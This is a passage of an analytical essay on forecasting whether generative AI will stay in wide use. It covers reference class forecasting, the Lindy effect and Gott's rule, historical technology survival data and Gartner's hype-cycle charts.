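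Their algorithm builds a separate class for every firm in every year. It ranks earlier records by one feature, such as profit margin, and picks those closest to the firm. Each class contains between 1 and 5 percent of the available records and never fewer than 20. The forecast is the growth those firms went on to achieve. The algorithm uses only results already known in the year of the forecast, so every test is out of sample.

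To score a class, the researchers looked at where each firm's actual growth fell in the forecast distribution. If the classes are good, 10 percent of firms should fall below the 10 percent mark, half below the middle, and so on. They measured the gap between the expected and actual marks at nine levels, from 1 to 99 percent, and added up the gaps.

They tried 27 features, three class sizes and four lengths of history. The best feature was how much a firm's profit margin had changed over the previous six to ten years. For growth one year ahead, its average gap was 0.17 percentage points. Grouping firms by industry, as analysts usually do, gave a gap of 0.73 points, and Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan's method of grouping them by sales gave 0.57. The industry classes are also evidence against applying Reichenbach's rule mechanically, because the 250 narrower industries had larger gaps than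 the 63 broad ones at all four horizons.

Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, then let the algorithm use several features at once. The most successful version reduced many features to two or three summary variables and included any past record close to the firm on at least one. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, so smaller is better.

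| Years ahead | Several features | Best single feature | All firms | Same industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.59 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 3.16 | 2.85 |

Using several features cut the gap by 71 percent one year ahead and by 38 percent ten years ahead, compared with the best single feature. Grouping a firm with all other firms gave better forecasts than grouping it with its industry at one, three and five years, but not at ten. Classes of firms that resembled the target in at least one respect also did better than classes of firms that resembled it in every respect. Theising takes this as support for the outside view, because requiring strict similarity made the forecasts worse.

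These are the best tests of class selection that bear on the problem, but they somewhat overstate how well the winners perform. Theising compared 67,420 combinations of features and settings at each horizon and picked the best by their scores in the same test, without trying them on fresh data or checking whether the differences were statistically significant. The score also gives more weight to whether the percentages match how often events happen than to whether they help distinguish one case from another. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be right about how often it rains, but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

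Another problem with the tests is that they include only firms that were still in the data when the forecast period ended, which was 97 percent of them after one year but only 48 percent after ten. Firms leave such records for many reasons, including mergers and bankruptcies, so the ten-year classes leave out many of the worst outcomes. This matters little for forecasting how fast surviving firms grow, but it would invalidate a forecast of whether AI will survive, because the cases would be selected by the very outcome being forecast.

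Two good reference classes can give different estimates for the same case. In 2018, 43 analysts forecast that Amazon's sales would grow by 14 to 23 percent the following year. About 12 percent of firms in the class chosen by one feature had grown faster than the highest forecast, compared with about 20 percent in the class chosen by several features. Both classes ranked near the top in their respective tests.

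No catalog of technologies comes close to 300,000 records, so nobody can repeat this procedure for AI. Still, a measured trend in the firm's own business predicted better than its industry label, so a forecaster might also do better comparing AI to technologies whose use was growing at a similar rate than to technologies that share a label such as "digital".

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side keeps returning to its own favorite class. One of his examples is the economist Robin Hanson, who compares the arrival of advanced AI to the farming and industrial revolutions and expects many competing AI systems. Another is Ray Kurzweil, who compares it to everything that improves exponentially, as computer chips have, and expects humanity to benefit. Yudkowsky says he has never been able to argue Hanson out of his analogy.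 He would rather discuss how a particular system would work and what would happen if somebody built it.

The complaint that people pick reference classes to suit their conclusions describes the dispute over AI's permanence quite well, since one side cites the printing press and the other cites the metaverse. But declaring that AI is unlike everything before it also lets people reach the conclusion they want, because it leaves only the inside view. The curriculum team in Israel had a detailed inside view and still badly underestimated how long its project would take. The two sides could do better by agreeing on the features that define the class before anyone looks up the outcomes.

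In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the phrase but not to the method. He once urged people to use the outside view much more, but later noticed them using the phrase for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The evidence for the outside view comes from reference classes, so people who use the phrase for other habits claim support they don't have. Kokotajlo wants everyone to stop using the phrase and say which method they mean.

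One reviewer replied that people also misuse the word "truth", and that this is no reason to give it up. Another reader still found the phrase useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his advice. His distinction between reference classes and analogies is worth keeping either way. He sees an analogy as something like a reference class with lower standards, since it can rest on a few cases and a weaker likeness. By that standard, "AI will go the way of the metaverse" and the comparison of AI with the printing press are both analogies with a single case.

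### Does AI have a class at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because no suitable reference class exists for that event. They concede that suitability is a matter of degree. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. It is harder to find a good reference class for political events.

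Narayanan and Kapoor take their example of a political event from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who considered whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had done by 2015. Tetlock suggested classing the event with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions, and he thinks such classes help even with events as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that extinction by AI is much less like past events. People have tried to class it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people, but none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3 percent and the median specialist forecaster put it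 at 0.38 percent, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

The argument does not apply to the question about 500 million weekly users. Many technologies have gained a huge number of users, and some kept them while others lost them, so this question is about as hard as Tetlock's political ones. The question about training large language models is different because a "no" would be a very rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95 percent confidence that the other is better. So we can't tell whether the chance of losing the know-how is 1 percent or one in ten thousand from a track record, or from a class of technologies with no losses in it.

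Estimating a probability by judgment instead of from a reference class does not avoid the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every theory of probability with enough content to guide reasoning and decisions. Its metaphysical part is that an event seems to have no single true probability. Hájek thinks this goes away once people accept that every probability is conditional. John Smith then has no unconditional chance of living to 61, only a chance given, for example, that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. The epistemological part is which condition to use when making a decision, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

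Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further, arguing that the reference class problem is not really a problem. On his account, a probability always comes from a method that simplifies the situation and then turns the simplified description into a number. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, presumably because they classed her with women who had the same genetic mutation. Other doctors could have used other categories and reached another figure, and neither figure would be a property of Jolie herself. Höltgen adds that even Hájek's conditions do not fix the number, because two mortality tables can give different rates for the same kind of patient.

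For Höltgen, a method is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that its forecasts over some set of events add up to the number of events that happen. If it gives each of 100 events a 60 percent chance, about 60 should happen. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so a forecaster should decide which set matters and pick a method they expect to be calibrated on it. An insurer, for example, cares about all its customers, so it chooses reference classes with that whole group in mind.

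This answer works well for insurers but less well for AI, as Höltgen more or less admits. Someone who faces a few grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, cannot assume that forecasts will be calibrated over so few cases. Past success gives some reason to trust the next forecast, but he suggests that more caution may be sensible when the stakes are high.

A forecaster can make the set larger by applying the same rule to other technologies. Suppose the rule gives each of 20 present-day technologies a 70 percent chance of staying in wide use until 2036, but the true chance is 50 percent. If their fates are independent, there is only about a 6 percent chance that 14 or more will last and hide the error. A smaller error is easier to miss. If the rule's forecast is 60 percent and the true chance is 50, 12 or more would last about a quarter of the time. The forecaster can also test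 the rule without waiting ten years by applying it to the technologies of 2006, using only what people could see in 2006, much as Theising's algorithm was applied to firms.

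## Technologies in wide use: how long they last

To tally what happened to widely used technologies, a forecaster needs yearly records of use that continue after a technology starts to decline. In *The CHAT Dataset* (2009), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn compiled such records from statistical yearbooks, trade bulletins and international agencies for 104 technologies in 161 countries, from about 1800 to 2003. Depending on the technology, they count machines (such as sailing ships), output (such as tons of steel from one kind of furnace) or users (such as households with cable television).

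### How many declined

Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, report a test on an early version of these data, with 115 technologies and 5,678 national records. Researchers fitted an S-curve to each record. The curve's speed parameter is positive when use climbs toward a ceiling and negative when use falls. The researchers judged a technology obsolete if the speed was negative in at least half of its national records. Fifteen technologies (13 percent) met this test. Comin and Mestieri name five: two old steelmaking methods (the Bessemer process and the open-hearth furnace), sailing ships, hospital beds and checks. They write that another technology had come to dominate in all five cases.

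Countries need fewer hospital beds partly because surgeons now send more patients home on the day of the operation, but hospitals still use them, so "obsolete" is too strong a word. The test also misses technologies whose use rose for most of the record and fell only at the end.

The technologies also had different lengths of time to decline, so 13 percent is not the chance of decline over any particular period. Sailing ships had two centuries, and cell phones had about twenty years. A technology still growing in 2003 is a censored case, meaning its outcome was unknown when the counting stopped. Some of those technologies, such as the landline telephone, have declined since. The data also mix everyday technologies with specialized ones. In the 2009 version, 44 of the 104 technologies are medical, including liver transplants.

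Following a fixed group of technologies from a fixed date solves some of these problems. Of the eight telecommunications technologies in the dataset, six were in everyday use in the United States by 1955: mail, newspapers, radio, telegrams, telephone lines and television. Fifty years later, only the telegram had fallen out of use. Since then, most Americans have also given up printed newspapers and landlines. Three of the six have therefore lost their mass use in 71 years, a rate of about 1 percent a year, which gives a 91 percent chance of lasting any given ten years.

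Six cases is a small sample, and another group fared much worse. An American office in 1955 relied on typewriters, carbon paper, adding machines and stencil duplicators, and by 2005 all four had lost their mass use. Generative AI resembles those office tools at least as closely as it resembles the mail. But computers, printers and photocopiers took over their work, just as email, websites and cell phones took over from telegrams, newspapers and landlines. If being replaced by something that does the same job doesn't count as a reversal, all ten technologies lasted.

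Two newer datasets are larger or more up to date, but they can't supply a survival rate. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) starts from 5,990 national records of 130 technologies but keeps only the 1,750 suited to measuring how fast use grew. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) studies 31 technologies chosen because rich and poor countries had widely adopted them.

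Both studies find that newer technologies spread faster. Greene and colleagues measure the time a technology takes to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual level. The median falls from 44 years for the oldest technology (1743) to about 7 years for the newest (2011). If the successors to a particular method, such as the large language model, also spread this fast, that method may stay in wide use for less time than older technologies did, even if people keep using AI for the same work.

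### Replacement

Replacement can be slow or fast. American telegram use peaked in the 1940s, but Western Union did not close its telegram service until 2006. American sales of photographic film peaked around 2000 and fell by more than 90% in a little over a decade. Telegrams probably took longer to replace because telephone calls left no written message, whereas digital cameras did nearly everything most people wanted from film, at no cost per picture.

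A column in Asharq Al-Awsat describes a similar pattern in British broadcasting licenses. When a new kind of license arrived, licenses for the older technology "vanished" rather than settling at a lower level. That is nearly right, although a few thousand households were still paying for black-and-white television licenses in the early 2020s.

The historian David Edgerton's book *The Shock of the Old* gives many examples of old technologies that stayed in use. He objects to histories that concentrate on inventions and say little about what people used. He told OUPblog that he saw many long-lived machines on visits to India, Malaysia, Argentina and Uruguay in the 1990s. SIGCIS's *The Shock of the Old*, a post by historians of computing, points out that the German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 was famous for its tanks but relied on horses. It distinguishes this kind of persistence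 from revival, as when enthusiasts return to film cameras, turntables and typewriters.

These cases show that a technology can remain in use after something better arrives, particularly outside rich countries. They don't show how often this happens, because Edgerton collects examples and doesn't count how many technologies in a class persisted.

He also writes, "Alternatives exist for nearly all technologies," which American Scientist quotes in its review. If he is right, claims of irreversibility are weaker, because a technology can stay in use for a century without being indispensable. People could go back to writing their own letters and computer programs, so generative AI would last because they preferred it, and a change in its price or quality could change their minds.

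### Abandonment

Technologies that people dropped without replacing them are much harder to find. The usual examples are the passenger airship and Concorde. German airships carried paying passengers across the Atlantic until May 1937, when the *Hindenburg* burned while landing in New Jersey, killing 36 people. Airplanes began regular passenger service on the route two years later, so the airship did have a successor. Concorde is a better example because no airliner as fast has replaced it.

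Neither the airship nor Concorde was ever in mass use. Only a few airships carried passengers across the ocean, and airlines flew just 14 Concordes. The publisher's description of Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* on Goodreads calls Concorde a costly failure. Both aircraft belong with technologies that never reached a mass market, so they are poor evidence about AI, which already has hundreds of millions of users.

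Bathing machines, roofed wooden carts that attendants rolled to the water's edge so that bathers could change in private, were common on British beaches in the nineteenth century. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a forum post, uses them as a test case for forecasting. They disappeared because bathers stopped minding if others saw them in swimming costumes, so nobody needed a replacement. Generative AI could disappear in the same way only if people lost interest in having text, images and code made for them, which seems unlikely.

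A more worrying precedent for AI is the removal of children's tonsils, which Comin and Hobijn include among their medical technologies. American surgeons did it far more often in the 1950s than they do now. The operation works as well as it ever did, but doctors came to doubt that most of the children needed it. Companies could likewise decide that AI brings them too little benefit. But tonsil removal hasn't disappeared, and American surgeons still perform it on hundreds of thousands of children a year.

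### Investment busts

Investment in a technology can collapse while its use keeps growing, which matters for AI because people who expect it to fade often predict a financial crash. In the 1840s, British investors rushed to buy railway shares. Parliament approved more than 200 railway acts in 1846 alone, and companies never built about a third of the lines it had authorized. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. Over the same period, the number of passenger journeys roughly doubled, because many of the lines that investors had paid for were opening.

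The dot-com crash was similar. The Nasdaq index, which includes many American technology companies, fell by almost 80 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Meanwhile, the number of internet users worldwide rose from about 400 million to more than 600 million. Many online companies failed, but their customers moved to other sites.

Railways and the internet are famous cases partly because they lasted, so they cannot show how often use survives a crash. They do show that a fall in share prices, or even a wave of bankruptcies, is weak evidence of a fall in use.

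AI may be more exposed to a loss of funding than railways were. Once a company had laid a railway line, keeping it open cost much less than building it had. An AI company pays for computing every time someone uses its chatbot, must replace its chips every few years, and gives much of the service away. If investors stopped covering those costs, companies might raise prices or limit free use, and the number of weekly users could fall sharply. It would probably stay well above zero, because people can already download capable models and run them on their own computers.

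### Forecasting from age alone

Some forecasters skip the comparison group and use only a technology's age. They rely on the Lindy effect, the idea that old things tend to last longer. In one common version, a thing has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the principle to Benoît Mandelbrot, who stated it in 1982, and Nassim Taleb, who popularized it.

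The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same rule by another route. Suppose someone comes across a technology at a random point in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If its age is a, it will last at least t more years only if its total life is at least a + t years, which means that the fraction already passed is at most a/(a + t). The chance of that is

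a/(a + t).

Gott first used this reasoning in 1969 on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. A random moment has a 50 percent chance of falling in the middle half of a thing's life, which gave the Wall a 50 percent chance of standing for another 2.66 to 24 years. It fell 20 years later.

One correct forecast at even odds is weak evidence, so Gott tested the rule on larger groups. He used the range that should contain 95 percent of outcomes, which puts the remaining life of a thing between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age. Of the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his 1993 paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the range. The time in office of 94 percent of 313 world leaders also fell within it, assuming none of the few still in power stays past the age of 100. But the ranges are extremely wide. For a play that has run for one year, the rule predicts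 that it will close between nine days and 39 years from now.

Ord explains why a technology's age can be informative even if technologies don't get sturdier with time. Suppose half of all new technologies are sturdy, with a 5 percent chance of falling out of use each year, and the other half are fragile, with a 30 percent chance. After ten years, 60 percent of the sturdy ones remain but only 3 percent of the fragile ones. About 95 percent of the survivors are sturdy, so the average yearly chance of falling out of use has dropped from 17.5 percent to about 6 percent, although no single technology has changed. Generative AI is still new, so its survival so far is only weak evidence that it is sturdy.

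### How old is AI?

Applying the formula to AI requires a starting date. The table uses three: the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the 2017 invention of the transformer (the neural network design behind today's language models), and ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what people typed.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of lasting 10 more years | Chance of lasting 20 more years |
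|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 years | 29% | 17% |
| Transformer | 9 years | 47% | 31% |
| ELIZA | 60 years | 86% | 75% |

The choice of starting date raises the reference class problem again, because it determines whether AI is compared with things that have lasted four years, nine years or sixty. Étienne Fortier-Dubois had the same difficulty dating inventions for his Historical Tech Tree. He writes in Asterisk that the light-emitting diode could date from 1927, when a Soviet scientist made a working one, from 1962, when American companies reinvented it, or from 1968, when the first practical displays appeared. He usually takes the first practical version, but admits that this is not always easy to identify.

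Some start dates don't fit the question of whether 500 million people will use generative AI every week in 2036. ELIZA never had a mass audience, so the 86 percent is at best the probability that people will still be making chatbots of some kind. The transformer's 47 percent applies to a method that a better design could replace without any loss to users. ChatGPT's release is the closest match for mass use, but it is still early, because generative AI reached 500 million weekly users only around 2025. Counting from then, its age is about a year and a half and the formula gives 13 percent.

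The formula behind the 13 percent figure applies only when a forecaster knows a thing's age and nothing else, and much more than that is known about generative AI. Cook, a mathematician who writes a blog on applied statistics, notes that evidence of a technology's growth or decline should change the estimate. Ord says that the estimate must be updated as soon as the forecaster learns anything about how long similar things last. The telecommunications technologies of 1955 fell out of mass use at a rate of about 1 percent a year, while the formula implies a 20 percent chance that a four-year-old technology will end within the next year.

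The formula also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment. But people mostly ask whether a technology is here to stay when it is new and much discussed, and hardly anyone asks it about the telephone. They are asking near the beginning if the technology will last a century, but may be asking near the end if it is a fad that will last five years, and the formula doesn't distinguish these cases.

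In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves raises a deeper objection, which holds even if the moment of observation is random. He accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but this describes a thing whose age the observer does not know. Suppose that every product of some kind lasts exactly ten years. Someone who comes across one at a random moment has an even chance of finding it in its first five years. Once they learn that it is four years old, they know that it has six years left, and the chance that it lasts ten more is zero, not 29 percent.

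Once something's age is known, a forecast of how much longer it will last depends on how long such things usually last, which is the information Gott's rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Caves shows that the rule is correct for a known age only if half of the things that reach any given age go on to double it, whether that age is a week or a thousand years. He recommends the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

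Dogs have a well-known typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs owned by people in his university department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age, so he should have expected to gain $3,000 from the six bets. He declined, saying that he did not bet and that his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by 2008, before any had reached twice its 1999 age, so Caves would have won every bet.

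Ord agrees that the age-based estimate can be badly wrong about individuals. If someone guessed at every birthday that each person would live as many more years as they had already lived, half the guesses would be too high and half too low, but the guesses would be far too low for small children and far too high for the very old.

Generative AI has no fixed lifespan, but some time scales do apply to it. Chips wear out or fall behind within several years, contracts come up for renewal, and the newest technology that Greene and colleagues measured typically took about seven years to go from early to nearly complete adoption. Caves adds that current observations are usually more useful than prior assumptions. For example, television had been in most American homes for only about a year in 1955, so the formula would have given it a 9 percent chance of lasting ten more. Anyone who looked at how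 quickly families were buying sets would have given it far better odds.

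## Hyped technologies: what the hype-cycle data show

The telecommunications services and office machines of 1955 were already in wide use when the count began. People who expect AI to fade usually have in mind technologies that caused great excitement before many people used them. The best-known record of such technologies is the series of hype cycle charts that Gartner began publishing in 1995. The Economist used these charts to estimate that six in ten technologies do not recover from the trough. How much we can infer about generative AI from that estimate depends on how Gartner chooses the entries, how it moves them along the curve, and why they leave.

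### How Gartner places a technology

The curve rises steeply, drops, and then climbs more gently to a level stretch. Linden and Fenn (2003), two Gartner analysts, describe the stages in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*. A breakthrough or public demonstration starts the cycle, usually before anyone can buy a product. Press coverage lifts the technology to a "peak of inflated expectations" while almost nobody is using it. Early trials then fail in public and it drops into the "trough of disillusionment", where some suppliers close or merge and others improve their products. If enough customers find a use for it, the technology climbs the "slope of enlightenment" to the "plateau of productivity", where mainstream use begins. Linden and Fenn roughly estimate that fewer than 5 percent of the intended customers have adopted a technology when it starts up the slope, and about 30 percent have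 when it reaches the plateau.

Linden and Fenn label the hype cycle's horizontal axis "maturity" and its vertical axis "visibility", but by 2026 Gartner was describing the horizontal axis as the technology's proven value over time and the vertical axis as expectations. Neither version measures how many people use the technology. Visibility also differs from expectations, since a scandal can make a technology more visible while lowering what people expect of it. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) criticize this ambiguity and doubt that one measure can represent everyone with an interest in a technology.

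Gartner's analysts agree on each technology's position by discussion. Early in the cycle they go mostly by the amount of hype, and later they give more weight to performance and adoption. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* lists stock market activity, media citations and clients' enquiries among the evidence they consider. A technology can also have different positions for different uses. In 2003 speech recognition was on the slope for call centers and in the trough for desktop computers.

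The analysts also decide what to include. Gartner (2025) picked the entries on its chart of emerging technologies from more than 2,000 technologies and frameworks it profiles each year, and the chart has 29 entries, according to a Gartner webinar. With so few places, a technology can drop off the chart because something newer seemed more interesting to Gartner's clients.

### Two counts

In 2016, Michael Mullany, a partner at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, reviewed 20 years of Gartner's emerging-technology charts. He found more than 200 technologies, of which more than 50 appeared in only one year. About a fifth of those that Gartner tracked for several years became obsolete without reaching the mainstream. Some of the most important technologies of the period never appeared. Mullany admired the idea of the hype cycle, but his firm's summary, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype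 Cycles*, says the predictions held up "not that well."

These figures allow only a rough failure rate. Suppose there were 200 technologies and 50 of them appeared only once. A fifth of the other 150 failed, which is 30, so the failure rate would be at least 15 percent. If the 50 that appeared once all failed too, the rate would be 40 percent.

The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024, using Gartner's data and its own calculations. It found that perhaps a fifth of the technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that many others, such as cloud computing, solar power and social media, spread without a bust.

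If this fifth and the six-in-ten estimate describe the same set of technologies, then half of the listed technologies enter the trough. Four in ten of those recover, and the ones that recover are the fifth that complete the cycle, so the share entering the trough is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

| What happened | Share of listed technologies |
|---|---|
| Entered the trough and recovered | 20% |
| Entered the trough and stayed down | 30% |
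| Never entered the trough | 50% |

The half that never entered the trough includes technologies that spread smoothly and technologies that disappeared before disappointment set in. The Economist did not say how many there were of each, so anywhere from 20 to 70 percent of the listed technologies could have reached wide use. "Perhaps a fifth" is also imprecise. If the true share is 15 percent, then 37.5 percent of technologies entered the trough, and if it is 25 percent, 62.5 percent did.

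The same article can therefore support different forecasts. The 40 percent recovery rate applies only to a technology already in the trough, and in August 2024 generative AI was just past the peak. A forecaster at that time needed the rate for all technologies at that point on the curve, which The Economist didn't give.

### Unfinished cases and changed names

The recovery rate also depends on how long technologies have had to recover. Linden and Fenn estimate that the fastest technologies pass through the cycle in two to four years, ordinary ones in five to eight, and the slowest in 10 to 20. Mark Raskino, another Gartner analyst, told The Irish Times that cycles last from 10 to 30 years. So when The Economist did its count in 2024, it was too early to tell whether many of the technologies that entered the trough in the late 2010s would recover.

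Suppose that of 100 technologies that entered the trough, 40 have recovered, 35 are dead and 25 are still in it. Counting the 25 as failures gives a recovery rate of 40 percent. Leaving them out gives 53 percent, and if all of them eventually recover, the rate will be 65 percent. The Economist's wording does not make clear how it treated technologies still in the trough.

Linden and Fenn's examples from 2003 show how much time can matter. They named four "ghost" technologies, which worked but interested too few users: internet terminals, interactive television, video on demand, and networking over power lines. They also named four "phoenix" technologies, which kept going back and forth between enthusiasm and disappointment: intelligent agents, artificial intelligence, collaboration software, and biometrics. A forecaster in 2003 might reasonably have written off all eight. Four are now in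 mass use: video on demand has taken over much of television, people unlock their phones with a fingerprint or their face, and collaboration software and AI are widely used. Intelligent agents may become the fifth. The eight are a poor sample because they were picked as illustrations, but Linden and Fenn picked them before anyone knew how they would turn out.

Name changes also make failures look more common than they are. Linden and Fenn point out that a technology can disappear from the chart because other products have absorbed it. Their example is push technology, which sends users information they haven't requested at that moment. Hardly anyone talks about push technology now, but every smartphone has push notifications. A technology can also split into several entries or merge with another, as machine learning and statistical regression did under the name "data mining" in the 1990s.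 In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, an analyst says that some technologies never leave the trough, and that the firm has to judge whether each one has gone away, become obsolete or been folded into something else. Anyone who counts entries by name has to make the same judgment.

If 15 of every 60 apparent failures survived under another name or inside another product, the recovery rate would rise from 40 to 55 percent. It would rise further under the rule that replacement by a successor doing the same job does not count as a reversal. For example, Linden and Fenn list analog high-definition television as extinct because digital high-definition television overtook it, but the digital version also gave people sharper pictures.

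There is also an error in the other direction, because a technology can recover without reaching mass use. Linden and Fenn's plateau begins when about 30 percent of a technology's intended customers have adopted it, and some entries have few intended customers. They mention mesh networks, which mattered mainly to companies that provide wireless service. A technology like that can complete the cycle without the public ever hearing of it. The share of trough entries that reached mass use must therefore be lower than the share that recovered, possibly much lower.

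### What researchers make of the method

The academic literature on the hype cycle is small and mostly critical of Gartner's method. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined the firm's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For tidal power, solar cells and electricity generation from gasified coal, they compared Gartner's results with the number of news articles and online searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the approach and advised Gartner to base it on a mathematical model so that it could measure what its analysts were estimating.

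Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggest keeping the idea that expectations rise, collapse and recover, though not necessarily Gartner's curve, and looking for that pattern within existing models of how technologies develop.

Shi and Herniman describe a study by Floortje Alkemade and Roald Suurs, who collected several thousand public statements of expectation about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype in all three technologies they followed. But Shi and Herniman complain that researchers have done little more than confirm that hype occurs. They say nobody has explained why it rises and falls or how it relates to later adoption, which a forecaster of AI's future needs to know.

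A technology's position on the hype-cycle chart is, by itself, a weak guide to whether it will last. *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reported that Gartner had put machine learning at the top of the peak, with blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin, close behind. Ten years later, machine learning is in almost every large online service, while blockchain's main use is still cryptocurrency. A forecaster who knew only their positions in 2016 would have given them nearly the same chance of lasting.

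The curve's shape can also mislead, because every technology drawn on it seems to be heading for the plateau. Linden and Fenn encourage this a little when they write of "the inevitable pattern of excitement and disillusionment", although they also describe technologies that die on the way. Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, complains that Bitcoin's promoters regularly use the chart to excuse failure as a passing dip. The Economist's count, whatever its faults, is a useful answer to them because it puts the chance of recovering from the trough below half.

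### Does it matter that Gartner lists what gets attention?

Technologies that succeed quickly often don't appear on Gartner's hype-cycle chart. Linden and Fenn say that instant messaging and text messaging spread with little fanfare and skipped both the peak and the trough. Gartner's list is therefore a biased sample of all new technologies and a poor basis for estimating how often inventions in general succeed.

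The hype-cycle data's focus on technologies that got a lot of attention matters less for AI than it seems to. Generative AI has had as much attention as any technology of the past twenty years, so these technologies are a fair reference class for it. A forecaster can also see how much attention a technology gets before its outcome is known. The main reason to use Gartner's charts is that Gartner published each one in the year it describes, so they include its mistakes.

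The more serious mismatch is the number of users. According to Linden and Fenn, a technology at the peak of hype usually works badly and has almost no adoption. The exceptions, which they call extreme "fast runners", are technologies whose adoption rises quickly before or during the peak, such as instant messaging, text messaging and peer-to-peer file sharing.

Generative AI had a huge number of users at its peak, so it fits the fast runners much better than the typical entry. All three examples did reasonably well, in that large numbers of people still do what they were used for. People still send text messages. The instant messaging services of 2003 have nearly all closed, but their users moved to newer ones. File sharing has shrunk a great deal, mostly because streaming services did the same job more conveniently. These three cases cannot supply a base rate, because Linden and Fenn picked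 them for having already taken off. Linden and Fenn add that such technologies are hard to detect in advance.

### A second list

*MIT Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has named ten breakthrough technologies in almost every year since 2001, and its 2026 list brought the total to 250. Its editors choose technologies they expect to matter, including many in medicine and laboratory science, while Gartner chooses technologies that its business clients ask about. The magazine's lists don't place technologies in stages as Gartner's hype cycle does, so a forecaster has to look up what became of each one.

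The first list, from 2001, has had the longest time to play out. It contained brain-machine interfaces, flexible transistors, data mining, digital rights management, biometrics, natural language processing, microphotonics, a method for untangling computer code, automated robot design, and microfluidics. The magazine's David Rotman returned to it some twenty years later and found all ten still relevant. But ordinary people use perhaps four of them every day, not always knowingly: data mining, digital rights management, biometrics, and natural language processing. Mostly specialists use the other six. The survival rate is therefore 100 percent if survival means that somebody still works on the technology, and about 40 percent if it means everyday use.

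That 40 percent figure matches The Economist's recovery rate by coincidence, since the two measure different things. With ten cases, the standard error is about 15 percentage points.

Later lists include clear failures. The 2015 list included Project Loon, Google's plan to provide internet access from high-altitude balloons. Google's parent company closed it in 2021. The 2021 list included GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI developed the first version of ChatGPT, and digital contact tracing, the phone apps that warned people when they had been near someone with Covid-19. The apps had a mass audience almost at once, and the one for England and Wales was downloaded more than 20 million times. The government shut it down in 2023, and it had no successor because few people still wanted the warnings.

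Contact tracing is the best example on either list of a digital technology that reached tens of millions of people quickly and then disappeared, which is the kind of example that would support the view that AI will fade. But it had a single purpose, which ended with the emergency that created it. People use generative AI for homework, computer programs, letters, translations and much else, and no single change would end the demand for all of them.

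### The AI winters

AI went through booms and busts long before Gartner published its first hype-cycle chart. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Progress was much slower. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and judged that its results had fallen far short of its promises. Britain then stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities, and American military agencies cut their support in the same decade. Researchers call such a period of reduced funding an AI winter.

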